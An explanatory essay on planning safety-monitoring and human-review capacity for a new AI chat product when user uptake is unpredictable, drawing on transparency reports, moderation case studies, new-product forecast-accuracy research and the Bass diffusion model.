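# Planning safety monitoring capacity when uptake of a new AI product is unpredictable

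## What has to be sized before an AI product launches?

Safety monitoring is the work a company does to detect and stop harmful use of its AI product after launch. For a chatbot, that means looking for fraud, child abuse material, help with planning violence and anything else the company's rules forbid. Software does most of the detection, people review what it flags, and a few specialists handle emergencies. All of this takes time to set up, so the company has to decide before launch how much capacity to have.

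A developer has to size safety monitoring before launch without knowing the product's uptake, meaning how many people will use it, and how much, over time after release. The product may have ten thousand users or ten million. Almost every quantity that safety staff plan with depends on uptake, and the easiest way to see how is to follow a single request through the system.

### One request, from the first check to the police

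Automated systems check conversations with a chat assistant while the model answers. At Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, these systems are versions of Claude called classifiers. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes several running at once, each tuned to one kind of harm. Uploaded images also go through hash matching, which converts each picture to a digital fingerprint and compares it with those of known abuse images. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, lists similar methods in *Transparency & content moderation* and also acts on user reports.

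A flag is a request, output or account that an automated system or a user report marks for a closer look. The flag rate is the share of all requests that are flagged, precision is the share of flagged items that turn out to be harmful, and prevalence is the share of all requests that are harmful, flagged or not. Suppose the software flags 10,000 requests out of 10 million and reviewers find 3,000 of them harmful. The flag rate is 0.1% and the precision is 30%. The prevalence is at least 0.03%, and finding out how much higher it is requires sampling the unflagged requests. *QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021), which describes Facebook's review system, gives the prevalence of hate speech there as 0.10 to 0.11% of content views in the third quarter of 2020.

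Some flags never reach a person. In *Design and Scheduling of an AI-based Queueing System*, Lee, Namkoong and Zeng (2024) model moderation as a kind of hospital triage, in which a first AI model drops the items most likely to be safe and the rest are divided among human reviewers. OpenAI explains in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) that it uses human reviewers because an automated system can detect a worrying signal without identifying the intent behind it. Reviewers read the surrounding conversation and look at the account's past behaviour, then dismiss the flag, act on it or pass it up for closer investigation. Flags still waiting for a decision form the backlog.

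Enforcement on a flag ranges from a warning to closing the account, and each appeal by a user adds more work. The July edition of Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of 2026, or about 63,000 a day. Spending three minutes on each ban would have kept about 525 people busy, so software probably decides many of them. Users appealed 398,000 times and won 42,000 of those appeals. The January 2026 edition gives 1.45 million bans, 52,000 appeals and 1,700 reversals for the previous half-year. Bans and appeals both grew almost eightfold, with appeals staying at roughly 3.5% of bans, and the share of appeals that succeeded rose from about 3% to 11%. Anthropic gives no reason for the growth in bans, which could come from more users, more abuse or stricter detection.

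A few cases become incidents, which are harmful or potentially harmful events that need a coordinated response beyond routine review, involving investigators, lawyers, engineers, and sometimes the police. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* describes sending conversations about harming other people to "a small team" that can ban accounts, and to the police if the threat is imminent. OpenAI counted over 200 police referrals in the third quarter of 2026, a little more than two a day. The figure is hard to interpret because the company published no breakdown and no earlier quarter to compare it with, as Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) points out.

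One ChatGPT account went through most of these steps, as O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described in a letter to Canada's minister for AI. In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system detected the account, human reviewers examined it, and the company closed it for breaking the usage policy. OpenAI considered referring it to the police but decided not to, because it saw no credible and imminent plan. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that Canadian police allege the account's owner killed eight people and injured about 25 in the town of Tumbler Ridge the following February. OpenAI then found that the same person had opened a second account, which its system for catching returning offenders had missed. O'Leary wrote that under its revised criteria the company would refer the first account today. The software detected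 that account in time, but the human decision about referral and the follow-up went wrong, and both need people with enough time to do them properly.

### The load formula and a running example

A company therefore has three things to size: automated monitoring, which has to check every request; review staff, who have to read the flags; and incident response, which has to be ready for the rare serious case. For the review staff the arithmetic is short:

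**daily review hours = users × requests per user × flag rate × review time**

Users and requests are daily figures, and review time is the average time a person needs to decide one flagged item, here in hours.

The maker of a hypothetical chat assistant forecasts 1 million daily users. Each user sends 10 requests a day, the software flags 0.1% of them, and a reviewer needs 3 minutes per flag. That makes 10 million requests, 10,000 flags and 500 hours of review every day. If each reviewer has 6 productive hours a day, the company needs 500 ÷ 6, which rounds up to 84 reviewers. Six hours is less than a full shift because a working day includes several stretches of inactivity. Makhijani and colleagues found that productive hours at Facebook often fell short of hours worked for this reason.

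The miss ratio is actual uptake divided by forecast uptake, so a ratio of 5 means five times as many people used the product as the company expected.

| Miss ratio | Daily users | Flags a day | Review hours a day | Reviewers at work each day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 million | 10,000 | 500 | 84 |
| 5 | 5 million | 50,000 | 2,500 | 417 |
| 50 | 50 million | 500,000 | 25,000 | 4,167 |

These are people at work on a given day. If reviewers work five days a week and the service runs all seven, having 84 at work each day takes about 118 on the payroll. The same load can be expressed as the average number of reviewers busy at any moment, called the offered load, which is arrivals per minute times review time in minutes. Ten thousand flags a day is about 7 a minute, and at 3 minutes each they keep an average of about 21 reviewers busy around the clock. The real requirement is higher because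 flags arrive in bunches and have to wait when every reviewer is busy. Queueing formulas account for this.

Automated monitoring depends only on the first two terms, users and requests. The example's 10 million requests average 116 a second, or nearly 5,800 a second at a miss ratio of 50. Classifiers that are themselves large models, as at Anthropic, need the same kind of computing power as the product, and they need more of it at the same time. Incident response has no comparable formula, because the number of users only loosely predicts the number of serious cases. A product with 200 such cases a quarter needs a team that can handle two on an ordinary day and perhaps ten on a bad one.

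### How quickly each kind of capacity can grow

A company that rents its computing power can often start more copies of an existing classifier within hours, if the cloud provider has chips available. Building a new classifier takes much longer. Lee and colleagues give a timescale of weeks to months for developing a prediction model, partly because the company has to validate it before use, and hours to days for decisions about scheduling reviewers. So automated monitoring can grow quickly only for the kinds of harm it already covers. If a surge brings a kind of abuse that nobody built a classifier for, the company has to rely at first on user reports and the people who read them.

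*Bluesky 2024 Moderation Report* (Rodericks, 2025) describes a similar case at the social network Bluesky. Until late August 2024, its moderators handled most reports within 40 minutes. Then a wave of new users arrived from Brazil, and the company had its first backlog of the year. Reports reached as many as 50,000 a day, which equals the number of flags in the example at a miss ratio of 5. Bluesky enlarged its Portuguese-speaking team, hired moderators through an outside contractor for the first time, and began automating more categories of report. The first of the new automation went into use in December, more than three months after the surge. It cut the handling time for clear cases to seconds but produced some false positives.

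Adding reviewers requires recruiting, screening, training and supporting them. Silver (2018), then Facebook's vice president of operations, described the company's process in *Hard Questions*. Facebook screened candidates for their ability to cope with violent images. New reviewers then had at least 80 hours with a live instructor, followed by practice on a replica of the review system, so they spent at least two working weeks in training before deciding a real case. Meta's *How review teams are trained*, updated in November 2024, gives the same 80-hour minimum. Reviewers then receive regular coaching and psychological support, which also require staff. Facebook had four clinical psychologists designing its programmes, and Bluesky started offering counselling in September 2024, in the middle of its surge.

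In the running example, 84 reviewers decide about 10,000 flags a day while 50,000 arrive, so the backlog grows by 40,000 a day. If the company found 333 suitable people on the first day and put them straight into training, about 560,000 flags would be waiting when they finished the two-week classroom part.

Hiring the 4,083 people that a miss ratio of 50 requires would take time. Facebook had 7,500 content reviewers in July 2018. By early December, it had over 30,000 people working on safety and security, about half of them reviewers, so it had doubled its review staff in roughly five months. At that pace, it could have added 4,083 people in under three months. But Facebook already had about 20 review sites, contractors on several continents and people who knew how to train newcomers. A company with 84 reviewers has much less to build on. Small teams can grow faster in proportion. By November,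 Bluesky said it had quadrupled its moderators, according to Engadget's *Bluesky's 2024 moderation report shows how quickly harmful content grew*, but it had only about 100 by January.

Outside contractors shorten the wait for new reviewers. TSPA's *Setting Up Content Moderation Teams*, a guide from the field's professional association, describes contracted review as easy to scale because the vendor handles hiring and premises. Contracted review works best when the rules are settled and reviewers can follow a written procedure, but a new AI product may have neither. Reviewers also need to know the users' language. Bluesky, for example, would have had little use for 300 extra English-speaking reviewers in the week Brazilian users arrived.

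Incident response is probably the slowest function to enlarge. TSPA's guide describes specialist investigators as staff employees who handle tens or hundreds of cases, where general reviewers handle thousands, and warns that this arrangement is hard to scale. Investigators need judgement and access to private data, which outside vendors may not have. OpenAI's advertisement for a *Senior Operations Analyst, User Safety & Risk Operations*, whose work can include incident response and launch preparation, asks for at least eight years' experience and offers $252,000 to $335,000 a year. Two weeks of classroom training can't replace that experience, so most of the people who handle a launch-week emergency will be people the company employed before the launch.

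Planning for too much capacity also causes problems. Makhijani and colleagues built their simulator partly because decisions such as hiring more reviewers "require long term planning and cannot be easily reverted".

### What testing can measure and what it cannot

Review time is the input a company can estimate most accurately, by timing trained reviewers on a batch of flagged test conversations. But individual review times vary widely around the average. At Facebook, Silver wrote, a reviewer could settle a nudity report within seconds, while impersonation could take much longer. The job times in Makhijani and colleagues' data run from a few seconds to many minutes. The 3-minute average in the example could come from nine quick flags at 1 minute each and one slow flag at 21. If two in ten flags are slow after launch, the average rises to 5 minutes and the company needs 139 reviewers instead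 of 84, even with the same number of users.

A company can partly measure the flag rate by running its classifiers on traffic from an early test group. It also partly controls the rate by choosing how suspicious an exchange must look before the software flags it. OpenAI promised the Canadian government that it would reassess those thresholds periodically. But people who join an early test are unlikely to behave like the public, and the rate can drift even when users look much the same. On Bluesky, the share of users who filed reports fell slightly between 2023 and 2024, from 5.6% to about 4.6%, yet reports per account, based on year-end totals, roughly doubled. Early tests are also a weak guide to requests per user, because early testers are often enthusiasts.

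The number of users is the input that no test before launch can measure. TSPA's guide suggests estimating volume from past data "in a similar space", which is sensible for a company adding a feature to a product it already runs but much less helpful for a product unlike anything before it. The formula multiplies its inputs, so a given percentage error in any of them changes the result by the same proportion, but the errors are unlikely to be the same size. If testing puts the average review time a fifth too low, at 3 minutes instead of 3.75, the example needs 105 reviewers rather than the planned 84. If the user forecast is too low by a factor of 50, it needs 4,167.

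## How far have forecasts of uptake missed, and in which direction?

Companies' forecasts for new products are often off by about half, and products that reach the market tend to sell less than forecast. A few forecasts have been too low by a factor of 50 or more. Safety staff need to know about both errors, because they will have some idle reviewers if a forecast is somewhat too high and will leave most flags unread if it is 50 times too low.

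### Surveys and studies of forecast accuracy

Kenneth Kahn, who studies product development, asked companies how accurate their new-product forecasts had been one year after launch. *New Product Forecasting Benchmarks*, in the PDMA Handbook of New Product Development, gives an average accuracy of 58% across six types of product. Accuracy was highest for cheaper versions of existing products (72%), followed by product improvements (65%), line extensions (63%), existing products taken to new markets (54%), products in a category new to the company (47%), and products new to the world (40%). The first general-purpose chat assistant belonged in the 40% group, while one launched now, into a market full of them, is closer to the 47% group.

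Accuracy normally means 100% minus the size of the error, so the average forecast for a new-to-the-world product was off by about 60%. If the company in the running example forecast 1 million daily users, a 60% error would mean it had either 400,000 or 1.6 million, and needed 34 or 134 reviewers instead of 84. Kahn's percentages don't show whether forecasts were too high or too low. They are also companies' own estimates, from a fairly small sample. For cheaper versions of existing products, only 29 respondents gave a figure, and their answers had a standard deviation of 22 percentage points.

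Some forecasters advertise much better results. Needel's *When Forecasts Go Wrong* reports that the commercial forecasting service BASES often quotes an error of no more than 20% in four cases out of five. That figure is the vendor's own, and it's more plausible for a new breakfast cereal, which resembles hundreds of earlier ones, than for a new kind of software. *The State of New-Product Forecasting* (Kahn and Chase, 2018) surveyed 100 companies and still described new-product forecasting as problematic.

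Research on the direction of the errors goes back at least to *The Relationship of Actual and Predicted Sales and Profits in New-Product Introductions* (Tull, 1967). In *Forecasting Methods for Marketing*, Armstrong, Brodie and McIntyre (1987) cited Tull as evidence on how biased new-product forecasts are, and suggested that companies might use such findings to adjust their own forecasts. But they also wrote that researchers knew little about how biases in judgement affect marketing forecasts in general.

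Studies of consumer technology are fewer still. Klopfenstein (1989), in *Forecasting consumer adoption of information technology and services*, collected forecasts for videodisc players and videocassette recorders from the late 1960s to the early 1980s and separated their correct assumptions from their incorrect ones. Stipp (2003), in *The need for better consumer research to improve new technology forecasts*, judged that practically all forecasts about new television technologies in the 1990s were wrong, and that the cause was identifiable mistakes rather than chance. Before high-definition television went on sale in the United States, three published reports gave widely differing sales forecasts, so a company that read only one would not have seen how uncertain the forecast was. *High-Definition Television* describes an analysis that found one of the three consistent with the sales history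 of home appliances.

The best data on the direction of forecast errors come from ordinary businesses, not product launches. *Rationalizing Firm Forecasts* (Bloom, Codreanu and Fletcher, 2025) reports on a survey of 6,594 mostly small American firms, run with a large payments company in ten rounds between 2019 and 2024. Each firm forecast its next-quarter revenue through the payments company, and the researchers compared 18,060 forecasts with the company's records. A forecast within 10% of the outcome normally earned $25, though in three rounds the researchers randomly varied the reward from nothing to $400. Only 18% of forecasts came that close, and the average forecast was 16% too optimistic. The firms also underestimated their own uncertainty, expecting about half the true variance.

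These firms had an easier task than a company launching a product, since they forecast only three months ahead and had their own sales history. But they had six employees on average, and the owner usually made the forecast. Large firms often employ professional forecasters, and Bloom and colleagues note that studies of such firms find smaller errors.

The researchers also tried four ways of improving the forecasts. The largest rewards cut the average optimism by about three quarters, but each extra $100 raised the share of accurate forecasts by only 0.9 percentage points. Most of the inaccuracy came from errors that differed from firm to firm, and these remained after the shared optimism shrank. Neither practice at forecasting nor thinking through different scenarios first had a measurable effect. An AI company that lowers its user forecast to correct for optimism should therefore expect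 the new number to be almost as uncertain as the old one.

### Why launched products tend to undersell their forecasts

Forecasts for launched products can be too high on average even when the forecasters have no bias. Suppose a company has four product ideas, each of which would attract 500,000 users. Its forecasters predict 250,000, 400,000, 600,000 and 750,000, which is correct on average. The company launches the product with the highest forecast and gets 500,000 users instead of 750,000, a miss ratio of 0.67.

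Ehrman and Shugan call this the survivor's curse in *The Forecaster's Dilemma*. A low forecast often stops a launch, so nobody learns what the product would have sold, and the forecasts that do meet reality are mostly the optimistic ones. The standard statistical correction moves a forecast part of the way towards the uptake of comparable products:

**best estimate = typical uptake + reliability × (forecast − typical uptake)**

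Reliability, which runs from 0 to 1, is the share of the variation among forecasts that reflects real differences between products. If comparable products typically attract 200,000 users, the forecast is 1 million and the reliability is 0.5, the best estimate is 600,000. In the running example, that would take 50 reviewers. Typical uptake is hard to determine. Goodwin (2016), in a talk on new-product forecasting, explained that people tend to ignore such base rates in favour of specific details about the product, which makes them optimistic. The formula also works best when uptake roughly follows a bell curve, so it is of little use for the rare product that spreads to fifty times the expected number of people.

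*From Noise to Bias* tested the selection effect in five experiments in which people chose a product to launch, forecast its demand and decided how much to produce. Their forecasts were unbiased for products considered in isolation but too high for the products they chose. The paper attributes this to people's tendency to use their own rough reading of the evidence directly as a forecast, without allowing for how unreliable it is. More complicated information made the problem worse, even when it was statistically equivalent to a simpler version. Under certain conditions, picking the product at random would have made more money. A second, independent forecast for the chosen product considerably reduced the overconfidence, even when the second person had the same information, probably because that person's errors had played no part in the choice. A company sizing its review team could take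 the same precaution with little effort by having someone outside the launch decision make a fresh estimate of users after the decision is final.

Incentives also lead some forecasters to be deliberately optimistic. Kahn, in *Identifying the Biases in New Product Forecasting*, describes managers who overestimate a new product's sales to get it approved. Klopfenstein (2005), in *Commercial Forecasters Continuing Erroneous, Conservative DVR Forecasts*, points out that a market research report sells better if it predicts upheaval than if it predicts the status quo.

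Overconfidence can also lower the sales themselves. In *Behavioral Reasons for New Product Failure* (Markovitch, Steckel and colleagues, 2014), 330 graduate business students in India each ran a simulated company for five hours. Overconfident students were more likely to forecast too many sales, because they set their prices too high. This should matter less for a free chat assistant.

Forecasters also have a reason to predict too little. An overestimate causes a visible loss, but nobody may notice when an underestimate stops a good product from launching. Ehrman and Shugan call the resulting caution prophet's fear. They show that this cautious bias before launch can cancel out the survivor's curse after it, so that forecasts for the products that reach the market look unbiased.

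The survivor's curse applies only if the forecast influences the decision to launch. If a company would release a cheap experimental product whatever the forecast, as AI developers sometimes do, there is less reason to expect the forecast to be too high. I suspect many of the worst surprises come from products like this, because nobody has much reason to think hard about the forecast.

### The mobile phone forecasts

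The best-known forecasts that were far too low were for the mobile phone. When Motorola showed reporters the first hand-held cellular phone in 1973, neither its engineers nor AT&T expected many consumers to want one, according to *Hold The Phone* in Invention & Technology. Motorola staged the demonstration mainly to persuade the US communications regulator not to give AT&T a monopoly on cellular service.

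In early 1984, Donald Porter, director of marketing at the American company Telephone and Data Systems, predicted that the US cellular market would grow to over 2 million subscribers by the end of the century. Fewer than 50,000 people had signed up at the time, and the prediction seemed boastful, according to *25 YEARS* (RCR Wireless News, 2008). The same article reports 97 million subscribers in 2000, about 48 times his forecast.

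A more famous forecast put the number of US subscribers in 2000 at 900,000, but accounts differ on who made it and when. WatersTechnology's *Toward Mobility* attributes it to the consultancy McKinsey, working for AT&T in 1980. *The Development of Cellular Phones* says AT&T made it in 1983. In a third version, the cellular entrepreneur Craig McCaw found it in an AT&T document in 1981. Porter's forecast is therefore the safer example.

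The actual numbers are firmer. *The Economic Impact of Third-Generation Wireless Technology*, a Clinton White House report, gives 86 million US subscribers at the end of 1999. For 2000, WatersTechnology gives 109 million rather than the 97 million above, probably because the two counts come from different points in a year of fast growth. These counts are 121 and 108 times the forecast of 900,000. According to another article in RCR Wireless News, the industry passed 1 million subscribers less than four years after its commercial launch in October 1983, so it had passed the forecast for 2000 by 1987. Growth also beat forecasts in other countries. In 1999 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, wrote that mobile growth was still exceeding most past projections.

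Price is part of the explanation. The first customers paid about $3,000 for a handset and more than $100 a month for service, so a forecaster in 1984 could observe demand only from people willing to pay that much. *The Development of Cellular Phones* reports that the average monthly bill fell from $185 in 1984 to $39 in 1999.

A longer forecast also gives an error in the growth rate more time to compound. Growing from 50,000 subscribers to 2 million in 16 years takes about 26% growth a year, and growing to 97 million takes about 60%. Porter's growth rate was a little less than half the actual rate, and over 16 years that made the forecast too low by a factor of 48. A launch forecast covers weeks or months, so such an error has less time to compound unless the product spreads much faster than mobile phones did, as Pokémon GO and ChatGPT later did.

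### Products that undersold their forecasts

In 1981 RCA launched a videodisc player and expected to sell 200,000 of them and millions of discs that year. *Videodisc Boom or Bust* (Television Digest, 1982) reports little public enthusiasm for RCA's system or Magnavox's rival system. Meanwhile, videocassette recorders were getting cheaper and their sales were booming. Forecasters who expected people to buy machines for watching films at home were right, but they misjudged which machine people would choose.

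European mobile operators misjudged when demand for mobile data would arrive. In 2000 they spent €110 billion in a few months on radio spectrum for third-generation (3G) networks, largely because they expected to sell data services. Evans, who covered the operators as a financial analyst at the time, recalls in *Mobile, smartphones and hindsight* that the first reasonably sized 3G phones reached Europe only in 2005 and that data services started to become interesting only in 2007. The mobile internet eventually reached billions of people, so the operators' expectation, which was far too high for the first five years, would have looked modest after fifteen.

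The direction of a miss can depend on when someone measures it. Markovitch and colleagues write that Apple cut the price of the original iPhone by a third two months after launch because sales were below expectations, and that the product then recovered fully. Klopfenstein thinks early market projections are usually too optimistic, but found in 2005 that most commercial forecasts for digital video recorders were far too conservative. A safety team has to staff for the first weeks, so early uptake matters most for its planning, but a disappointing launch is a poor reason to dismantle the review team.

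### Comparing the misses

Percentages are a poor way to compare these errors. A forecast can be too high by at most 100% of itself, because uptake can't fall below zero, but it can be too low by any amount up to the number of people who could use the product. WatersTechnology describes the 900,000 forecast as 99% wrong, which measures the error against the actual figure. Measured against the forecast, the error is about 12,000%. The choice of base matters for surveys like Kahn's. As a percentage of the outcome, a forecast that is 50 times too low is off by 98% and one that is 100 times too low is off by 99%, yet for the same forecast the second case needs twice as many reviewers.

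The miss ratio avoids this problem. The table applies each ratio to the running example, in which the company planned for 84 reviewers. In the table, Bloom and colleagues' 16% is a forecast of 116 against an outcome of 100, and Kahn's 60% error is a share of the forecast.

| Forecast | Expected | Actual | Miss ratio | Reviewers needed in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-quarter revenue of small firms, average bias | 116 | 100 | 0.86 | 72 |
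| New-to-the-world products, average error | 100 | 40 or 160 | 0.4 or 1.6 | 34 or 134 |
| US mobile subscribers in 2000, Porter | 2 million | 97 million | 48 | about 4,000 |
| US mobile subscribers in 2000, attributed to AT&T or McKinsey | 900,000 | 97 million | 108 | about 9,000 |

The mobile forecasts in the table looked at a whole industry 16 years or more ahead, while the others looked at single firms or products a few months or a couple of years ahead. The table shows how large misses can be, but not how likely they are at a launch. It also shows that staffing can be off by far more when a forecast is too low than when it is too high. If nobody uses the product, the company has hired 84 reviewers it didn't need, but if the miss ratio is 48, it is short by almost 4,000 reviewers.

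The evidence that forecasts are usually moderately too high is reasonable but indirect. When companies choose products by their forecasts, a selection effect toward over-forecasts is almost mathematically inevitable, and the experiments reproduce it. Bloom and colleagues found optimism in real businesses, but these were small and already had sales. Kahn's survey supports a moderate size for the miss but doesn't show whether forecasts were too high or too low.

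The claim that enormous under-forecasts are rare has much weaker support, because nobody has counted them. People retell the 900,000 forecast because mobile phones spread worldwide, and nobody would remember it if the number had turned out to be 700,000. Journalists and speakers chose the famous cases because they were extreme, so we can't tell from them how many ordinary forecasts were made for each extreme one. Some under-forecasts are also hidden, because when a company drops a product over a low forecast, there are no sales to prove the forecast wrong. AT&T's error is visible only because other companies built the networks it gave up when the government broke up its monopoly. AT&T later paid around $12 billion for McCaw's company to get back into the business.

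Any plan based on the average miss depends heavily on how rare large underestimates are. Suppose nine launches in ten have a miss ratio (actual uptake divided by forecast uptake) of 0.6 and the tenth has a ratio of 50. The average is about 5.5, even though 90% of the forecasts were too high. Staffing for that average means 462 reviewers, about nine times as many as nine of the launches need and about a ninth of what the tenth needs. If the large miss happens once in a hundred launches instead, the average falls to about 1.1 and the plan to 92 reviewers. We can't tell from the surveys and studies of past forecasts which of these frequencies is closer to the truth.

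## Can diffusion models predict uptake before launch?

A diffusion model is an equation for how a new product spreads through a population over time. Marketing researchers have used such models since the 1960s to forecast sales of televisions, phones and satellite subscriptions. They appeal to safety teams because they replace a single number in the plan, such as 1 million daily users, with a curve of adoption over time. But the curve depends on three inputs, all of which a company has to guess before launch.

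### The Bass model

Frank Bass, an American marketing professor, published the standard diffusion model in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969) and tested it on eleven products. It starts from the people who haven't adopted the product yet. At any moment, each of them has some chance of adopting. Part of that chance, p, is constant and covers people who adopt independently, perhaps because they saw an advertisement. The rest grows as more people adopt, because people imitate each other, and q sets how strongly they do so. If m is the market ceiling, meaning everyone who will ever adopt, and Y is the number of adopters so far, each remaining person's chance is p + qY/m. There are m − Y people left, so new adopters arrive at the rate

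**dY/dt = (p + qY/m)(m − Y)**

Multiplied out, the right-hand side is pm + (q − p)Y − (q/m)Y². Plotted against Y, this is an upside-down parabola, so the rate rises, peaks and falls. Its slope is zero at Y = m(q − p)/2q, which is always less than half the ceiling. Putting that value back into the equation gives the highest rate, and solving the equation for Y over time gives the date on which it occurs:

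**peak rate = m(p + q)² / 4q**

**peak time = ln(q/p) / (p + q)**

The adoption rate peaks after launch only if q is larger than p. Otherwise it is highest on the first day and then declines. Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn illustrate this second pattern with blockbuster films in *The Bass Model*.

For past products, p averages about 0.03 a year and q about 0.38. With those values, adoption peaks 6.2 years after launch, when new adopters are joining at a rate of 11% of the ceiling per year. If q is 0.865 instead, the peak comes after 3.8 years, at a rate of 23% per year. Underestimating q can therefore lead to a forecast with about half the actual peak rate, more than two years too late.

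A safety team's load includes requests from earlier adopters as well as new ones. The table applies the model to the running example. It assumes a ceiling of 28 million people, which gives about 1 million users after one year, and that everyone who adopts becomes a daily user and stays one.

| Assumptions | Users after 1 year | Reviewers | Users after 3 years | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.03, q = 0.38, m = 28 million | 1.0 million | 84 | 4.2 million | 352 |
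| q raised to 0.865 | 1.3 million | 108 | 8.8 million | 733 |
| p lowered to 0.01 | 0.34 million | 29 | 1.5 million | 126 |
| m raised to 280 million | 10 million | 835 | 42 million | 3,512 |

In the first year, q matters least. At launch there are no users to imitate, so early uptake depends almost entirely on p and m. On launch day the model gives p × m ÷ 365, or about 2,300 new users. More than doubling q raises the number of reviewers needed at the end of the first year by 24, while raising m tenfold adds about 750. Unfortunately, research on forecasting with the Bass model has mostly concentrated on estimating p and q and has taken m from elsewhere.

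### Forecasting by analogy

Before launch there are no sales to fit a curve to, so forecasters usually fit the Bass model to the history of a similar earlier product and reuse its p and q. They have to estimate the ceiling separately, because the earlier product may have spread in a similar way through a much smaller or larger market.

Most researchers recommend estimating the ceiling from surveys, population data or managers' judgement, according to Goodwin, Meeran and Dyussekeneva (2014) in *The challenges of pre-launch forecasting of adoption time series for new durable products*. Survey answers need correcting, since many people who say they will buy a product never do. One approach weights each answer by what happened with earlier products, for example 0.96 for the group most likely to buy and 0.36 for the next group. But many buyers are imitators, who decide only after they hear about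 other people's experience, and a survey before launch can't capture that. Goodwin and colleagues expect the error to be larger the more novel the product is.

The method has had at least one notable success. In 1992, two years before satellite television subscriptions began, Bass and his co-authors forecast the first five years of subscriptions for DirecTV. They combined a survey of potential customers with managers' judgement that subscriptions would grow more like cable television in the 1980s than colour television in the 1960s. *DIRECTV* calls the result "quite good" compared with actual subscriptions from 1994 to 1999. The forecasters were judging their own work on five annual figures, but they made the forecast before launch, which is rare in this literature. Their task was also easier because satellite television resembled a service that millions of households already paid for.

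A much larger test gave worse results. Goodwin, Dyussekeneva and Meeran (2013), in *The use of analogies in forecasting the annual sales of new electronics products*, split American sales records for consumer electronics at 1995. Twenty-three older products, including the video recorder and the fax machine, served as possible analogies for forecasting the annual sales of 21 newer ones, including smartphones, digital cameras and MP3 players. The researchers compared the forecasts with 210 actual figures and measured each error relative to the product's average annual sales.

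| Where p and q came from | Average error |
|---|---|
| The new product's own sales, fitted afterwards | 13.7% |
| The best single analogy, picked with hindsight | 30.1% |
| The average of all 23 analogies | 53.3% |
| The five most similar analogies | 53.4% |
| A regression on product characteristics | 53.8% |
| The single most similar analogy | 64.9% |
| One analogy picked at random | 69.3% |
| Published averages for consumer electronics, from two studies | 69.0% and 103.1% |

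The researchers scored every product on 13 characteristics, such as whether it was portable and how many days an average earner would have to work to buy it, to find the most similar one. The product chosen this way was not a significantly better analogy than one picked at random. Averaging several analogies helped, but there was little to gain beyond five or six, and random sets of three or five did about as well as matched ones. Predicting that a new assistant will spread "like the smartphone" therefore probably adds less information than it seems to.

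The errors of around 50% also understate how wrong a real pre-launch forecast would be, because the researchers set the ceiling to the value that best fitted each new product's later sales, which nobody could have known at launch. Most of the remaining error comes from getting the shape and timing of the curve wrong. A company that also misjudged the ceiling by a factor of ten would have that error as well.

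One reason the analogies did badly is that people were adopting new products faster. After allowing for the number of years of data, Goodwin and colleagues estimated that q was 0.485 higher for products launched from 1996 on. Adding that to the average of 0.38 gives the 0.865 in the example above. That is probably too high, because the same equation gives a gap of only about 0.28 for products with ten years of data, and their regression's forecasts of q were too low by 0.26 on average. With q at 0.64 (0.38 plus 0.26), new adopters peak after 4.6 years at about 18% of the ceiling, still well above the 11% implied by the historical average. Goodwin and colleagues suspected that the internet had strengthened word of mouth, and also cited an argument that faster price cuts were responsible. Either cause would apply at least as strongly to a free chat assistant, so q values from older products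 are likely to be too low for it.

Analogies also come from a biased sample. Estimating a product's p and q takes several years of sales data, so the sample includes few failed products. Lilien and colleagues warn that forecasts based on past successes will make almost any new product look promising, and they recommend including the probability of failure. This bias works in the opposite direction to the rise in q, but the two may not cancel out.

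Forecasting by analogy works better when the new product differs only slightly from earlier ones. Kellogg Insight's *How to Predict Demand for Your New Product* (2017) describes a study of 133 Dell computer products, in which researchers grouped products by the shape of their sales history and used each group's shape to forecast sales of new launches. Their forecasts were about 9% more accurate than Dell's own. For most of the products, the best shape was a simple triangle. But the method needed an estimate of total demand, which Dell could make because it had sold many similar computers. An AI company that releases the fifth version of an established model is in a similar position. Goodwin and colleagues conclude in their 2014 review that, for radical innovations, the chance of finding a product with a similar pattern may be so low that forecasting by analogy is inadvisable.

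Really new household products also tend to have a slow start that a Bass curve can't reproduce. Studies in the same review found that sales took an average of ten years to take off. Bass advised against applying his model until adoption had reached 1–3% of its peak level. One clue available before launch is the time between a product's development and its launch. Kohli, Lehmann and Pae (1999), in *Extent and Impact of Incubation Time in New Product Diffusion*, found that products with a longer gap had a lower p and took longer to reach peak sales. Accounting for this gap significantly improved forecasts early in a product's life.

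### Fitting the curve to early sales

Bass's most famous forecast was about colour television. By 1966 sales in the United States were booming, and manufacturers had built capacity for 14 million sets, according to INFORMS's *Who Is Frank M. Bass?* (1998). Bass predicted that sales would peak in 1968 at around 7 million or a little less. Sales did peak that year, and some manufacturers went out of business. The overcapacity lasted at least until 1970, when colour tube plants ran at 48% of capacity, according to Television Digest (1971).

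Bass's estimate of the size of the market was close to other short-run forecasts. *The Color Television Industry*, an analyst's report from November 1966, projected sales of 6.5 to 7.0 million sets for 1967, with possible further growth. The following year, Time reported that manufacturers had expected more than 7 million and had since cut their estimates by a million. The trade magazine Mart (1968) expected sales of about 6 million in 1968. Unlike the analyst, Bass saw that growth was about to stop. This is a good result for the model. Before signing long contracts for reviewers, a safety team would benefit from knowing when growth will end.

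But Bass made that forecast after launch. Colour sets had been in production since 1954, so he had more than ten years of figures to work with. Output was flat in the early years, at between 80,000 and 90,000 sets a year from 1956 to 1959, according to Reitan's *Early Color Television Receiver Production*. A curve fitted to those four years would have given no reason to expect more than 4 million sets in 1966.

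Fitting a curve to early data also produces systematic errors. In *Bias and systematic change in the parameter estimates of macro-level diffusion models*, Van den Bulte and Lilien fitted the Bass model repeatedly to twelve innovations, adding later observations each time. On average, when observed adoption grew by 10%, the estimated ceiling rose by about 5% and the estimated q fell by about 10%. They then simulated adoption that followed the Bass model exactly, so any error had to come from the fitting. Under realistic conditions, the fit could underestimate the ceiling and p by 20% and overestimate q by 30%. The estimated ceiling was often close to the number of people who had already adopted.

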